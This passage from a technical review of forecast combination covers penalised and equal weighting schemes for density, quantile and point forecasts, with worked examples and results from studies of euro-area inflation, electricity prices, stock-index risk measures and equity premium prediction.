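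They also try subset averaging, which applies the best-average rule to past scores instead of past errors. With 19 forecasters and groups of up to four, the search covers 5,035 mixtures at each date.

### A test on simulated forecasters

Diebold, Shin and Zhang simulated 20 forecasters with 20 past periods, and repeated this 10,000 times. Each forecaster sees a noisy signal of the level of the series and reports a normal distribution that ignores the noise. Even the better forecasters are overconfident, since the variance of their errors is more than four times the variance they report. In one design, all the signals are equally good. In the second, half of them have noise with five times the standard deviation of the rest. The table gives average log scores, where higher (less negative) is better. The ridge and entropy penalties use the λ that turned out best.

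| Method | Equal signals | Half much noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | −1.15 | −1.64 |
| Simplex constraint alone | −1.31 | −1.29 |
| Simplex and ridge | −1.15 | −1.19 |
| Simplex and entropy | −1.15 | −1.27 |
| Best average of exactly 10 | −1.18 | −1.18 |
| Best average of up to 10 | −1.33 | −1.33 |

With equal signals, the best penalties were strong enough to match the simple average. With unequal signals, the simplex constraint alone kept fewer than five forecasters, dropping some good ones. Adding a ridge penalty raised the number to almost nine. The entropy penalty gained little because it can't exclude the ten poor forecasters, and making it strong raises their weights too.

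Averaging exactly ten forecasters worked well in both designs, but someone combining forecasts in practice would not know to choose ten. When past scores also determined the size of the group, the rule kept fewer than four forecasters and did worse than the simplex constraint alone. Twenty periods are too few to choose both the size of the group and its members.

### Euro-area inflation

In the same study, Diebold, Shin and Zhang combined year-ahead inflation forecasts from 18 members of the European survey, who give probabilities for ranges of inflation. They merged the ranges into 11 and added an artificial 19th forecaster that gives each range the same probability. They estimated the weights over a rolling window of up to 20 quarters and evaluated the mixtures on 75 surveys from 2001 to 2019. The third column converts the log score back into a probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities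 given to the actual outcomes.

| Forecast | Log score | Probability of the outcome | Forecasters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex and ridge | −1.86 | 15.6% | 5.0 |
| Simplex and entropy | −1.87 | 15.4% | 19 |
| Best average of exactly 4 | −1.87 | 15.4% | 4 |
| Simplex constraint alone | −1.88 | 15.3% | 3.5 |
| Best average of up to 4 | −1.90 | 15.0% | 2.2 |
| Simple average | −1.98 | 13.8% | 18 |
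| Best individual | −2.02 | 13.3% | 1 |
| Median individual | −2.17 | 11.4% | 1 |

Every regularised mixture beat the best individual forecaster, who could not have been identified in advance. The worst forecaster scored −2.56, below the −2.40 from giving all 11 ranges equal probability.

Most of the gain came from the simplex constraint, which improved on the simple average by 0.10. Ridge added only 0.02 more, with λ chosen in hindsight. This is encouraging in practice because the simplex constraint needs no tuning. But the simple average covers only the 18 real forecasters, so some of the gain may come from the artificial forecaster. The 75 overlapping forecasts also cover fewer than 19 separate years.

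The effect of regularisation changed with the Great Recession. Before it, the simplex and best-average mixtures moved probability from inflation of 1–1.5% to inflation of 1.5–2.5%, which corrected forecasts that were too low. Afterwards, they moved probability from the centre (1–2.5%) to both tails (below 0.5% and above 3%), which corrected the overconfidence of the survey's simple average.

A calibration check supports this reading. For each quarter, Diebold, Shin and Zhang calculated the probability that the forecast had given to inflation at or below the actual figure. If forecasts are well calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. From 2008 onward, the simple average's values clustered near both ends because inflation fell in the tails of the forecast too often. The best average of up to four forecasters reduced the clustering.

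The simple average was too narrow even though mixing widens a forecast. The variance of an equally weighted mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. The regularised mixtures were presumably wider because they favoured forecasters who reported more uncertainty. RMSE would not reflect this improvement if the mean of the mixture stayed the same.

### Building quantiles from point forecasts

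Electricity prices are among the most volatile series, because large amounts of power are hard to store and supply must match demand at every moment. A power plant failure can cause a price spike, while too much wind or solar power can push prices below zero. Most models of these prices produce only point forecasts, so there are few density forecasts to combine.

Quantile regression averaging builds a distribution from the point forecasts themselves. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) credits it to Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron. Teams using versions of it took the top two places in the price track of a 2014 international energy forecasting competition. For each quantile level τ, the method fits

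quantile forecast = β₀ + sum over i of βᵢfᵢₜ

by minimising the pinball loss. If the price y is above the quantile forecast q, the loss is τ(y − q), and if it is below, the loss is (1 − τ)(q − y). For a 90% quantile forecast of 100 euros, a price of 150 costs 45 and a price of 50 costs only 5. Raising the forecast by one euro saves 0.9 whenever the price is above it and costs 0.1 whenever the price is below. These balance when 10% of prices are above the forecast, as they should be for a 90% quantile.

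*Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) explains that the forecaster gets a 90% interval by fitting the 5% and 95% quantiles separately. The interval can therefore widen as prices rise. With one point forecast f, suppose the 5% quantile is −5 + 0.8f and the 95% quantile is 5 + 1.3f. The interval runs from 27 to 57 euros when f is 40, and from 75 to 135 euros when f is 100. Another advantage of quantile regression, according to *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (2025), is that it needs no strong assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

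The method performs poorly with more than a few point forecasts, and according to *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* (2023) its intervals tend to be too narrow. Overfitting is a likely cause. A year of data has only three or four days below the 1% quantile, but a regression on 25 forecasts has 26 coefficients to fit.

A simple remedy is to average the point forecasts first and use the average as the only regressor. *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) cites evidence that, when the forecasts all come from one model fitted to windows of different lengths, this works better than using them as separate regressors. The simple average is therefore a strong competitor here too.

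### Adding a lasso penalty

Uniejewski and Weron (2019), in *Regularized Quantile Regression Averaging for probabilistic electricity price forecasting*, proposed adding a lasso penalty instead. For each quantile, they minimise

sum over t of (pinball loss in period t) + λ · (sum over i of |βᵢ|)

The lasso's shrinkage toward zero does less harm here than in the earlier example with two inflation forecasts. When prices are far from zero, reducing the total weight raises the pinball loss quickly, so a moderate penalty mainly removes large positive and negative weights that offset each other. The lasso can also keep different forecasts for different quantiles.

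*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) applies the same penalty in a quantile regression on market data rather than on forecasts, so its results are not evidence about combination weights.

*Forecasting wholesale electricity prices to support decision-making in power companies* (Uniejewski, 2023) gives the full results of the original trial. The trial used 25 forecasts from one regression model, fitted to windows of 56 to 728 days. The quantile regressions used the latest 364 days. The tests covered 825 days in Poland and 1,464 days in the Nordic market.

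The strongest competitor was an equally weighted mixture of 25 distributions, each built from one of the point forecasts. At the best λ, the lasso reduced the average pinball loss from 6.18 to 6.05 in Poland and from 0.73 to 0.71 in the Nordic market, a drop of 2% to 3%. Choosing λ in advance by BIC worked almost as well.

Interval accuracy improved more clearly in the centre of the distribution than in the tails. Uniejewski tests separately for each hour of the day whether the share of prices inside the interval differs from the intended share. The table shows how many of the 24 hours passed at the 1% significance level.

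| Method | Poland, 50% interval | Poland, 90% interval | Nordic, 50% interval | Nordic, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the point forecasts first | 10 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Lasso, λ chosen by BIC | 17 | 12 | 22 | 17 |

Half of the 90% intervals in Poland still failed. *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging* concludes that the lasso does not completely solve the problem of narrow intervals, and these figures fit that conclusion better than the thesis summary's claim that the problem was overcome.

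### What the forecasts earned

The Polish trial also measured trading value. A company with a small battery buys 1 megawatt-hour in a cheap hour and sells 0.8 later the same day, because the battery loses a fifth of the energy. The day before, it bids to buy at a high quantile of the price in the cheap hour and offers to sell at a low quantile of the price in the expensive hour. With the 80% and 20% quantiles, each order should have an 80% chance of being accepted. If the market accepts only one of the orders, the company completes the trade at the balancing-market price.

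| Basis for trading | Profit over the test period (zlotys) |
|---|---|
| Same two hours every day | 33,065 |
| Point forecasts | 37,722 |
| Equally weighted mixture, 20% and 80% quantiles | 44,088 |
| Lasso, λ chosen by BIC, 20% and 80% quantiles | 45,396 |

Moving from point forecasts to the equally weighted mixture raised the profit by 17%, and the lasso added another 3%. Most of the gain therefore came from forecasting a distribution instead of a single value. The 3% is for the lasso's most profitable pair of quantiles. Uniejewski tested six pairs, and with λ chosen by BIC, the lasso beat the equally weighted mixture in four of them, with an average advantage of about 2%. The best result was a profit of about 12 euros a day, before the cost of the battery.

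### German prices through the energy crisis

The pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine made German electricity prices from 2020 to 2024 a harder test. Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025) forecast these prices in *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts*. They trained 25 neural networks that differed only through the randomness of training, and sorted the networks' forecasts each day from lowest to highest.

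They also proposed an alternative to the lasso that has no λ. It requires every weight except the constant to be non-negative, because they reasoned that a higher point forecast should never lower a quantile of the price. The weights don't have to sum to one. In the table, the interval columns give the average pinball loss at the two ends of the interval, including any constant multiplier used in the paper. The yearly columns give the average pinball loss over 99 quantiles. Lower values are better.

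| Method | 98% interval | 80% interval | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.088 | 4.227 | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 |
| Average the point forecasts first | 0.855 | 4.055 | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 |
| Lasso | 0.788 | 3.853 | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 |
| Non-negative weights | 0.781 | 3.864 | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 |

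The lasso reduced the loss by 28% for the 98% interval and by 9% for the 80% interval, compared with no penalty. Regularisation helped most in the tails, where the regression has the fewest observations.

The lasso's advantage over averaging first was smaller, at 2.8% in 2021 and only 0.1% in 2022, the most turbulent year, when losses were more than twice as large. This fits the theory that extra unpredictable variance reduces the gain over the simple average, although one year can't establish the pattern.

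Non-negative weights did about as well as the lasso, and the differences between the two were mostly insignificant. They were also much faster to compute, taking about 20 seconds for a day's forecasts against 600 for the lasso, which requires testing 20 values of λ for every quantile. Both methods gave zero weight to most of the forecasts. The lasso kept 12% and the non-negative version kept 14%, or three to four out of 25.

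Lipiecki and Uniejewski found that both methods mostly kept the lowest and highest forecasts of the day, using the lowest more often for low quantiles and the highest more often for high ones. The networks differ only by chance, so these choices can't reflect lasting differences in skill. The gap between the lowest and highest forecasts shows how widely the networks' forecasts vary, which probably helps to predict how uncertain the next day's price is.

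## Results for financial returns, volatility and commodity prices

Most of a day's move in a share index comes from news, so forecasters can say little about its direction. They can say much more about its likely size, because large moves tend to follow large moves. Volatility forecasts differ widely in quality, so estimated combination weights can favour the better ones. Return forecasts are nearly all poor, and most combinations of them are only slightly better or worse than a constant forecast.

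### Forecasting large losses

Banks often measure a portfolio's risk by its value at risk, a low quantile of the next day's return. At the 2.5% level, a value at risk of −2% means the return should fall below −2% on one day in 40. Expected shortfall is the average return on those days. If returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, value at risk is −1.96% and expected shortfall is −2.34%. Value at risk does not measure how far losses go beyond the threshold, and the Basel III banking rules emphasise expected shortfall instead.

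No proper score exists for expected shortfall alone, but Fissler and Ziegel showed in 2016 that the two measures can share one. Taylor and Wang (2025), in *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall*, fit their combination weights with a score of this kind. Write VaR and ES for the two forecasts, both negative, and r for the return. Apart from a constant, the loss is

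log|ES| + VaR/ES + (VaR − r) / (0.025 · |ES|)

where the last term counts only if r is below VaR. Suppose one method forecasts −2 and −2.5, and a more cautious one forecasts −2.4 and −3. On an ordinary day their losses are 1.72 and 1.90. On a day with a return of −3, they are 17.7 and 9.9. The cautious method costs 0.18 more on each ordinary day and saves 7.8 on the bad one, so it is better if such days come more often than about once in 44. A few days therefore have a large influence on the weights.

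Taylor and Wang used six share indices: the AORD in Australia, the DAX, the FTSE 100, the Hang Seng, the Nikkei and the S&P 500. Each series has 5,400 trading days and ends in May 2022. They fitted the individual methods on rolling windows of 1,800 days, fitted the weights on 1,800 days of the resulting forecasts, and tested on the last 1,800 days, which include the crash of March 2020.

The full pool has 90 methods. The simplest take the quantile of the past 100 to 1,800 returns. Most of the others model how variance changes from day to day, using daily returns, the gap between the day's highest and lowest prices, or realised variance, which is the sum of squared five-minute returns. Smaller pools of 27, 14 and 6 methods are subsets of the 90.

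### Ridge penalties on risk forecasts

Weights fitted separately to value at risk and expected shortfall could produce an impossible result, an expected shortfall above the value at risk. Taylor and Wang avoid this by combining the value-at-risk forecasts with one set of weights, w, and the gaps between value at risk and expected shortfall with another, x. Both sets satisfy the simplex constraint. Suppose two methods have values at risk of −2 and −3 and gaps of 0.5 and 1. With w = (0.5, 0.5) and x = (0.8, 0.2), the combined value at risk is −2.5, the combined gap is 0.6 and the expected shortfall is −3.1.

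With 90 methods there are 178 free weights. The regularised version minimises

average loss + λ₁ · (sum over i of wᵢ²) + λ₂ · (sum over i of xᵢ²)

Both penalties pull the weights toward equality because each set of weights sums to one. The table gives skill scores, the percentage by which each combination's loss is below that of a simple benchmark that uses the quantile and tail average of the past 250 days. The skill scores are averaged over the six indices and five scoring functions, and higher is better. Taylor and Wang also repeated the whole exercise with 900-day windows.

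| Methods in pool | Simple average, 1,800 days | No penalty, 1,800 days | Ridge, 1,800 days | Simple average, 900 days | No penalty, 900 days | Ridge, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 14.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| 27 | 13.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 16.5 |
| 14 | 14.0 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 16.4 | 16.6 |
| 6 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 17.3 | 17.1 |

With 1,800-day windows, the ridge penalty lowered the skill score at every pool size. With 900-day windows, it raised the score for the pools of 27 and 14 but lowered it for the pools of 90 and 6. The penalty changed the score by at most half a point, or about 0.6% of the loss.

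The penalty looks better when judged by average rank. With 90 methods and 1,800-day windows, it improved the average rank from 8.9 to 7.5 in a field of 20. A method can have a better average rank but lower average skill if it often wins by a little and occasionally loses by a lot. The same thing happened with 900-day windows, where the rank improved from 9.7 to 8.2 while the skill score fell. With so many weights to estimate, the combination seems to have become more consistent across indices under the penalty but lost its largest gains.

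These differences may be due to chance. The model confidence set procedure discards methods until it can no longer rule out any of the rest as the best. For the pool of 90 with 1,800-day windows, the simple average, the unpenalised weights and the ridge weights each survived on all six indices for two of the scores and on five indices for the other three. A test of 1,800 days should contain only about 45 returns below the value at risk, which is not many for comparing methods this similar.

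### Why the penalty gained so little

The simple average was the weakest of the three combinations in every row of the table, with both window lengths. The error added by using equal weights, b, was therefore large compared with the error added by estimating the weights, v, and the best share s was small.

Equal weighting was also a flawed target because the pool as a whole underestimated risk. When most forecasts err in the same direction, averaging them keeps the error, and shrinking the weights toward equality brings it back into the combination. Taylor and Wang found that with 90 methods and 1,800-day windows, two combinations without performance weights did about as well as the weighted ones. One drops the mildest forecasts and averages the rest. The other turns each method's pair of forecasts into a full distribution and averages the probabilities, which gives more extreme results than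 averaging the forecasts themselves.

Choosing λ₁ and λ₂ was also hard. Taylor and Wang held out the last quarter of each window to choose them. In a window of 1,800 days, that quarter is 450 days, with about 11 returns below the value at risk. In a window of 900 days, it has about six such returns.

The split may also have made the penalty too strong. Because the loss in their criterion is an average, the best λ falls as the window gets longer. A λ tuned on three quarters of a window is therefore about a third too large for weights refitted on the whole window.

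A cruder kind of regularisation did better with short windows. The "relative score" method gives each forecast a weight proportional to

exp(−λ · its total past loss)

and uses the same weights for both risk measures. The forecaster estimates only λ. At λ = 0 the weights are equal, and a very large λ puts all the weight on the method with the best record. If one method's total loss is 10 lower than another's, setting λ to 0.1 gives it about 2.7 times the weight. With 900-day windows this method scored 15.7, 16.7, 16.9 and 17.4 for the four pools, from largest to smallest. It beat the ridge weights in all four and matched or beat the unpenalised weights. Like ridge, it can move between equal and unequal weights, but it does so along a single path that depends only on each method's own record. It ignores the correlations, which are the hardest part to estimate.

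### Why a small, diverse pool helped

Reducing the number of methods from 90 to six raised the skill of the unpenalised weights from 14.5 to 14.9 with long windows and from 15.7 to 17.3 with short ones. The number of free weights fell from 178 to 10, which matters more when the window is short.

Cutting the pool from 90 methods to six lost little information, because many of the 90 are similar. Fifty-four are versions of GARCH, a model in which today's variance depends on yesterday's variance and squared return. They differ in the assumed distribution, in whether falls raise the variance more than rises do, and in the measure of volatility. The pool of six contains two of these GARCH models, two simple benchmarks, one model of the quantile itself and one based on a related measure called an expectile. Two of the six use realised variance.

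Reducing the pool, however, lowered the simple average's skill from 14.1 to 13.6 with long windows and barely raised it with short ones. The two simple benchmarks make up a third of the small pool, so equal weighting gives them a third of the total weight. Reducing the pool therefore lowered v and raised b, and both changes reduce the best amount of shrinkage. This is consistent with ridge scoring below unpenalised weights in the pool of six with both windows. With 900-day windows, even using only whichever of the six had the best recent record scored 17.1, the same as ridge and well above the simple average's 15.2.

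Taylor and Wang chose the small pools by judgement, looking for variety and for methods they expected to be accurate. Their judgement drew on years of published research into similar data, which a forecaster in a newer field would not have. The trial does not show that a lasso could have picked an equally good six from the 90.

The shorter windows also improved the simple average, which has no weights to estimate. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the individual methods, which adapted faster to recent conditions. Since both windows changed together, the trial can't show whether short windows were also better for the weights.

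### A two-stage rule for share returns

Predicting the return itself is much harder. Feng and colleagues forecast the US equity premium, the return on the S&P 500 minus the return on Treasury bills, with monthly data from 1996 to August 2019. They ran a separate regression on each of 13 predictors, including the ratio of dividends to prices, interest rates, inflation and past volatility, and combined the 13 forecasts.

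Their rule, introduced earlier, estimates the weights on one stretch of data and calculates s from the next. The calculation extends the identity for averaging two forecasts. For weights that sum to one,

mean squared error of the combination = sum over i of wᵢMᵢ − sum over pairs of wᵢwⱼDᵢⱼ

where Mᵢ is the mean squared error of forecast i in the second stretch and Dᵢⱼ is the mean squared gap between forecasts i and j. Let ŵ be the estimated weights and h the vector of differences between equal and estimated weights. The value of s that minimises the error is

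s = h′(M − Dŵ) / (h′Dh)

This gives the same s as the earlier regression on validation errors, with the same limits of 0 and 1, but it shows where s comes from.

Suppose two forecasts have mean squared errors of 20 and 22, a mean squared gap of 4 between them, and estimated weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The combined forecast's mean squared error is 19.84 with the estimated weights and 20 with equal weights. The formula gives s = 0.375, which moves the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and lowers the error to 19.75.

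Feng and colleagues prove that s is zero if the error covariance matrix is the same in both stretches. They assume that the first-stage weights are optimal for that matrix. In practice the weights contain sampling noise, so a high s may reflect noisy weights, a change in the covariance matrix, or both.

The noise was probably severe, because in some versions of the test the first stretch began with only 12 months of data for 13 forecasts. Since the weights sum to one, 12 of them are free, and 12 free weights can normally fit 12 outcomes exactly. The dates also imply that these first "forecasts" were fitted values from the regressions' own estimation period, which is the leak described earlier.

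### The gain at one month depends on the split

The standard measure in this field is the out-of-sample R², the percentage by which a method's mean squared error is below that of the historical average return. A negative value means the historical average did better. Feng and colleagues tested the combinations on data from January 2007 to August 2019 and tried eight ways of dividing the earlier data. The table gives the one-month results. The p-values are for the two-stage rule against the historical average.

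| First fit of regressions (months) | Months for weights, then for s or λ | Two-stage rule | p-value | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 12, 120 | 5.41% | 0.06 | −7.23% | −5.97% | −8.11% |
| 54 | 18, 114 | 1.08% | 0.23 | −7.95% | −4.42% | −6.61% |
| 54 | 24, 108 | 1.07% | 0.22 | −5.40% | −7.77% | −6.48% |
| 54 | 30, 102 | 0.83% | 0.25 | −3.13% | −1.68% | −4.13% |
| 54 | 48, 84 | 2.50% | 0.17 | −4.75% | −0.97% | −0.34% |
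| 42 | 6, 126 | 1.12% | 0.22 | −13.32% | −10.47% | −8.60% |
| 42 | 12, 120 | 1.17% | 0.22 | −2.12% | −1.50% | −3.32% |
| 42 | 48, 84 | 1.74% | 0.22 | −0.70% | 0.11% | −0.13% |

The simple average had an R² of −0.27%. The two-stage rule therefore lowered the squared error relative to the simple average by 5.7% at its best split and by 1.1% at its worst. It beat the historical average in all eight rows, but these results are not independent because the rows share the same test months and most of the same data. None of the p-values is below 0.05.

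The 5.41% is an outlier. The median of the eight results is about 1.1%, and the same division into 12 and 120 months gave only 1.17% when the first regressions used 42 months instead of 54. A forecaster in 2006 could not have known which split would do best, so about 1% is a better guide to how well the rule performs. The dividend–price ratio was the only one of the 13 predictors with a positive R² on its own at this horizon, and that R² was only 0.77% or 0.87%.

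Of the 24 results for lasso, ridge and elastic net, 23 are negative. The regressors are the 13 forecasts, so these methods penalise combination weights, but they shrink them toward zero rather than toward equal weights. All three methods also learned their coefficients only from the first stretch of data, and they did much better when that stretch contained 48 months.

Feng and colleagues also swapped the two periods, fitting the coefficients on the longer, later one and tuning on the earlier one. All three penalised regressions improved much at long horizons, and ridge became the strongest method for two-year returns. The failures in the table therefore have more to do with short training data and the shrinkage target than with penalties in general. Egalitarian ridge fitted on the longer period would have been a fair comparison for the two-stage rule.

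### Other methods lead at longer horizons

The table gives the out-of-sample R² for average returns over 1 to 24 months, when the first regressions use 54 months of data. The two-stage column shows the range over five splits. Discounted weights are inversely proportional to each forecast's past squared errors, and an error's influence falls by 10% a month. The shrinkage rule is Blanc and Setzer's, which calculates s from the same data as the weights.

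| Horizon (months) | Simple average | Two-stage rule | Discounted weights | Shrinkage rule | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.3% | 0.8% to 5.4% | −0.3% | −7.6% | −19.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.9% to 3.8% | 5.0% | −14.1% | −25.9% |
| 6 | 7.7% | −9.7% to 6.2% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 16.8% | 14.5% to 32.4% | 32.9% | 42.7% | 42.3% |
| 24 | 35.5% | 29.1% to 37.6% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 65.9% |

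Discounted weights performed best at the three- and six-month horizons. They leave out the covariances between forecasts and adapt quickly, since an error loses half its influence in about seven months. At one and two years, the estimated weights did far better than equal weights, and the shrinkage rule hardly changed them. The two-stage rule did worse than the simple average at six months in all of these splits. When the first regressions used 42 months of data, its results at that horizon ranged from −27.5% to 15.0%.

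Feng and colleagues suggest that short-horizon forecasts need protection from noise, while at longer horizons the differences between forecasts persist and are worth estimating. This agrees with the theory, in which unpredictable shocks raise v and leave b unchanged. But the long-horizon figures are too high to take at face value. Monthly forecasts of two-year returns over less than 13 years cover only about six non-overlapping periods, one of which includes the 2008 crash.

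The weights for horizons longer than one month may also have drawn on outcomes from the test period. The training and validation periods run to December 2006 at every horizon. If those dates refer to the month in which a return began, the last two-year return wasn't known until the end of November 2008. The weights for a two-year forecast starting in January 2007 should use only returns that began by January 2005. The one-month results would not be affected.

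The eigenvalue evidence is also weaker than it looks. Feng and colleagues find that the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix Σ nearly equals its average row sum at short horizons, and they take this as a sign that Σ is close to the condition that makes equal weights optimal. But a large common shock brings these numbers together whatever the best weights are. Suppose the errors of two forecasts share a shock with variance 100 and have separate noise with variances of 1 and 2. The average row sum and the largest eigenvalue are both about 201.5, yet the optimal weights are two thirds and one third. Because the shared shock makes up most of the error variance, using equal weights instead raises that variance by less than 0.1%.

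### What the forecasts were worth

A forecast with a small R² can still be valuable to an investor. Feng and colleagues considered an investor who uses the forecast each month to divide money between shares and Treasury bills, can borrow up to half of their wealth to buy shares, and dislikes variance. Compared with using the historical average, the two-stage rule was worth between 2.2% and 6.8% a year to this investor, depending on the split, and the simple average was worth 2.0%. After trading costs, the two-stage rule had a Sharpe ratio between 0.72 and 0.99, against 0.68 for the simple average and 0.55 for holding shares throughout.

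These gains do not closely follow forecast accuracy. In the first row of the split table, the lasso had an R² of −7.23%, but its Sharpe ratio was 0.79 and its value to the investor was 2.8% a year, both better than the simple average's. A forecast can be wrong about the size of returns and still keep an investor out of shares during a crash. In a test that begins in 2007, a few months of 2008 probably account for much of the difference between strategies.

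When Feng and colleagues extended the data to December 2024, the two-stage rule still led at the one-month horizon, but accuracy was noticeably lower overall. They note that this agrees with Denk and Löffler's 2024 reappraisal of combination forecasts for the equity premium. Some of the original gain may have been luck, but the predictors may also have lost value as investors learned to use them.

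### Shrinkage in calm and turbulent markets

In the version of the two-stage rule with 6 and 126 months, s was at least 0.9 in two thirds of the one-month forecasts. It fell after early 2015, mainly in the calm market of 2017 and early 2018, and rose again when volatility returned. The rule therefore produced weights closer to the estimated ones in quiet periods and closer to equal weights in turbulent ones.

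Risk forecasts showed the opposite pattern. Taylor and Wang tested a combination that shifts between the simple average and the relative score method as the average value-at-risk forecast changes. For the FTSE 100, the weight on the simple average tended to be lower when volatility was high.

The two patterns are compatible because turbulence affects the two kinds of forecast differently. For return forecasts, it mostly adds error that every forecaster shares, which makes the weights noisier without making the choice between forecasts more important. For risk forecasts, volatility is the target. A method that uses five-minute prices reacts to a crash within a day, while the quantile of the past 250 days takes weeks, so the gap between good and bad methods is probably widest at such times. Whether a volatile market calls for more shrinkage therefore depends on what is being forecast. The evidence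 for this is thin, since it comes from one version of each method and one index in each case.

### Choosing return forecasts before averaging them

The simple average has another weakness when each forecast uses a single predictor. Averaging already shrinks the forecast strongly toward the historical mean return, and it may shrink it too far. Suppose one of 12 predictors implies that next month's return will be 1.2 points above normal, and the other 11 give no signal. The simple average rises by only 0.1 points. David Rapach and Guofu Zhou make this argument in a chapter of *Machine Learning for Asset Management*, edited by Jurczenko (2020).

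Their remedy is the combination elastic net, which applies Diebold and Shin's idea of selecting first and averaging afterwards:

1. Make a forecast from each predictor separately, using only the data available at the time, and record these forecasts over a holdout period.
2. Regress the actual returns on the forecasts over that period, with an elastic net penalty and no negative coefficients.
3. Discard the coefficients and take the simple average of the forecasts that had non-zero ones.

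If the procedure keeps three forecasts, including the useful one, the combined forecast in the example rises by 0.4 points instead of 0.1. The procedure doesn't allow negative coefficients, so it excludes any forecast that is useful only with its sign reversed. Rapach and Zhou choose λ with a version of the Akaike information criterion corrected for small samples, so they don't need to divide the data into folds.

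Rapach and Zhou applied the method to monthly S&P 500 excess returns with 12 predictors, including valuation ratios, interest rates, inflation and three signals based on past prices. Their data begin in 1927. They used the first 20 years to fit the initial regressions and the next ten as the first holdout period, then evaluated the forecasts from 1957 to 2018. This evaluation period has 744 months, almost five times as many as in the test by Feng and colleagues, and includes many more recessions. They report that the elastic net step substantially improved on the simple average and was valuable to an investor who dislikes variance. The lasso gave similar results.

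This is consistent with the negative elastic net results in the split table. Those forecasts used the penalised coefficients directly, and the coefficients were initially estimated from as few as six months of data. Rapach and Zhou use the penalty only to choose forecasts, on a holdout period of at least ten years, so the final weights are not shrunk toward zero.

### Penalties inside a single model

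The chapter in Jurczenko also describes an ordinary elastic net, which puts all 12 predictors into one regression and penalises their coefficients. This produces a single forecast without combining others. Zero is a natural target for the coefficients because they apply to predictors rather than to forecasts.

The distinction is easy to miss in work on volatility. A common model of realised variance predicts tomorrow's value from the averages over the past day, week and month. An analyst can add dozens of other predictors and use a lasso to select among them, or build a separate forecast from each predictor and use a lasso to penalise the weights on those forecasts. Both approaches apply a lasso to realised variance, but only the second is forecast combination, so good results for the first are not evidence about how to weight forecasts.

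### Prices, price changes and variances

For commodities such as crude oil, the effect of a penalty also depends on whether the forecasts are of prices or of price changes. Suppose oil costs $80 a barrel and two forecasters predict $82 and $90. A penalty that shrinks the weights toward zero and leaves each at 0.25 produces a forecast of $43. If the forecasters instead predict the changes, $2 and $10, the same weights give a rise of $3 and a price of $83. With price changes, shrinking the weights toward zero moves the combined forecast toward today's price, which is itself a competitive forecast in most commodity markets.

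When the weights sum to one, the choice makes no difference. Equal weights give $86 either way, and a penalty toward equality has the same effect on both versions. With free weights, adding a constant does not solve the problem for prices. If oil had averaged $60 over the estimation window, a strong penalty toward zero would pull the forecast toward $60, however far the price had moved since.

Weights and penalties fitted to the squared errors of variance forecasts can depend almost entirely on a few turbulent days. Suppose the variance is 1 on 36 days and 25 on another 4, and a method misses by 20% every day. Its squared errors add up to 1.44 on the calm days and 100 on the turbulent ones, so the 4 turbulent days account for about 99% of the total. Fitting to the logarithm of the variance instead gives every 20% miss the same influence, and the turbulent days then account for a tenth of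 the total.

Averaging forecasts in logarithms also lowers the combined forecast. With equal weights, variance forecasts of 1 and 4 average to 2.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 2. A bank that needs an unbiased forecast of variance therefore has to scale the result up, and it must estimate that adjustment from the same few turbulent days.

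## When the gains fail

In a stable series, the right amount of shrinkage beats both estimated and equal weights on average. This no longer holds if the forecasters' errors behave differently after the estimation window. Even without such a break, the gain can be too small to matter, or the penalty can pull the weights toward a poor target.

### Breaks that reverse the ranking

Let a be the simple average's error in the new period and u the error of the combination that still uses the old optimal weights. A forecaster who starts from equal weights and moves a fraction k of the way toward the old weights (so k = 1 − s) has the error a + k(u − a). Its variance is

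Var(a) − 2k · [Var(a) − Cov(a, u)] + k² · Var(u − a)

When k is small, the last term is negligible. A small step away from equality therefore helps only if

Cov(a, u) < Var(a)

If Σ has not changed, the condition holds unless equal weights are already optimal. After a break it can fail.

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors and past error variances of 1 and 4, their past optimal weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The table gives the combined error variance for three possible futures.

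| New variances | Old weights | Two thirds of the way to equality | Equal weights | New optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 (no break) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.40 | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 4 and 1 | 2.60 | 1.60 | 1.25 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the covariance (1.10) is below the simple average's variance (1.25), so a small step from equal weights toward the old weights helps. The best mixture has weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and an error variance of 1.20. The old weights overstate the first forecaster's advantage, but shrinkage corrects for that. In the third row, the forecasters have swapped places and the covariance is 1.70, so every step toward the old weights raises the error.

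With more forecasts, the condition depends on the covariance of each forecast's error with the simple average's error. The average of these covariances under the old weights must be lower than their unweighted average. The old weights can be badly wrong in size as long as they still favour the right forecasts overall. A new shock that hits every forecaster equally adds the same amount to both averages, so a burst of volatility is not by itself a break of this kind.

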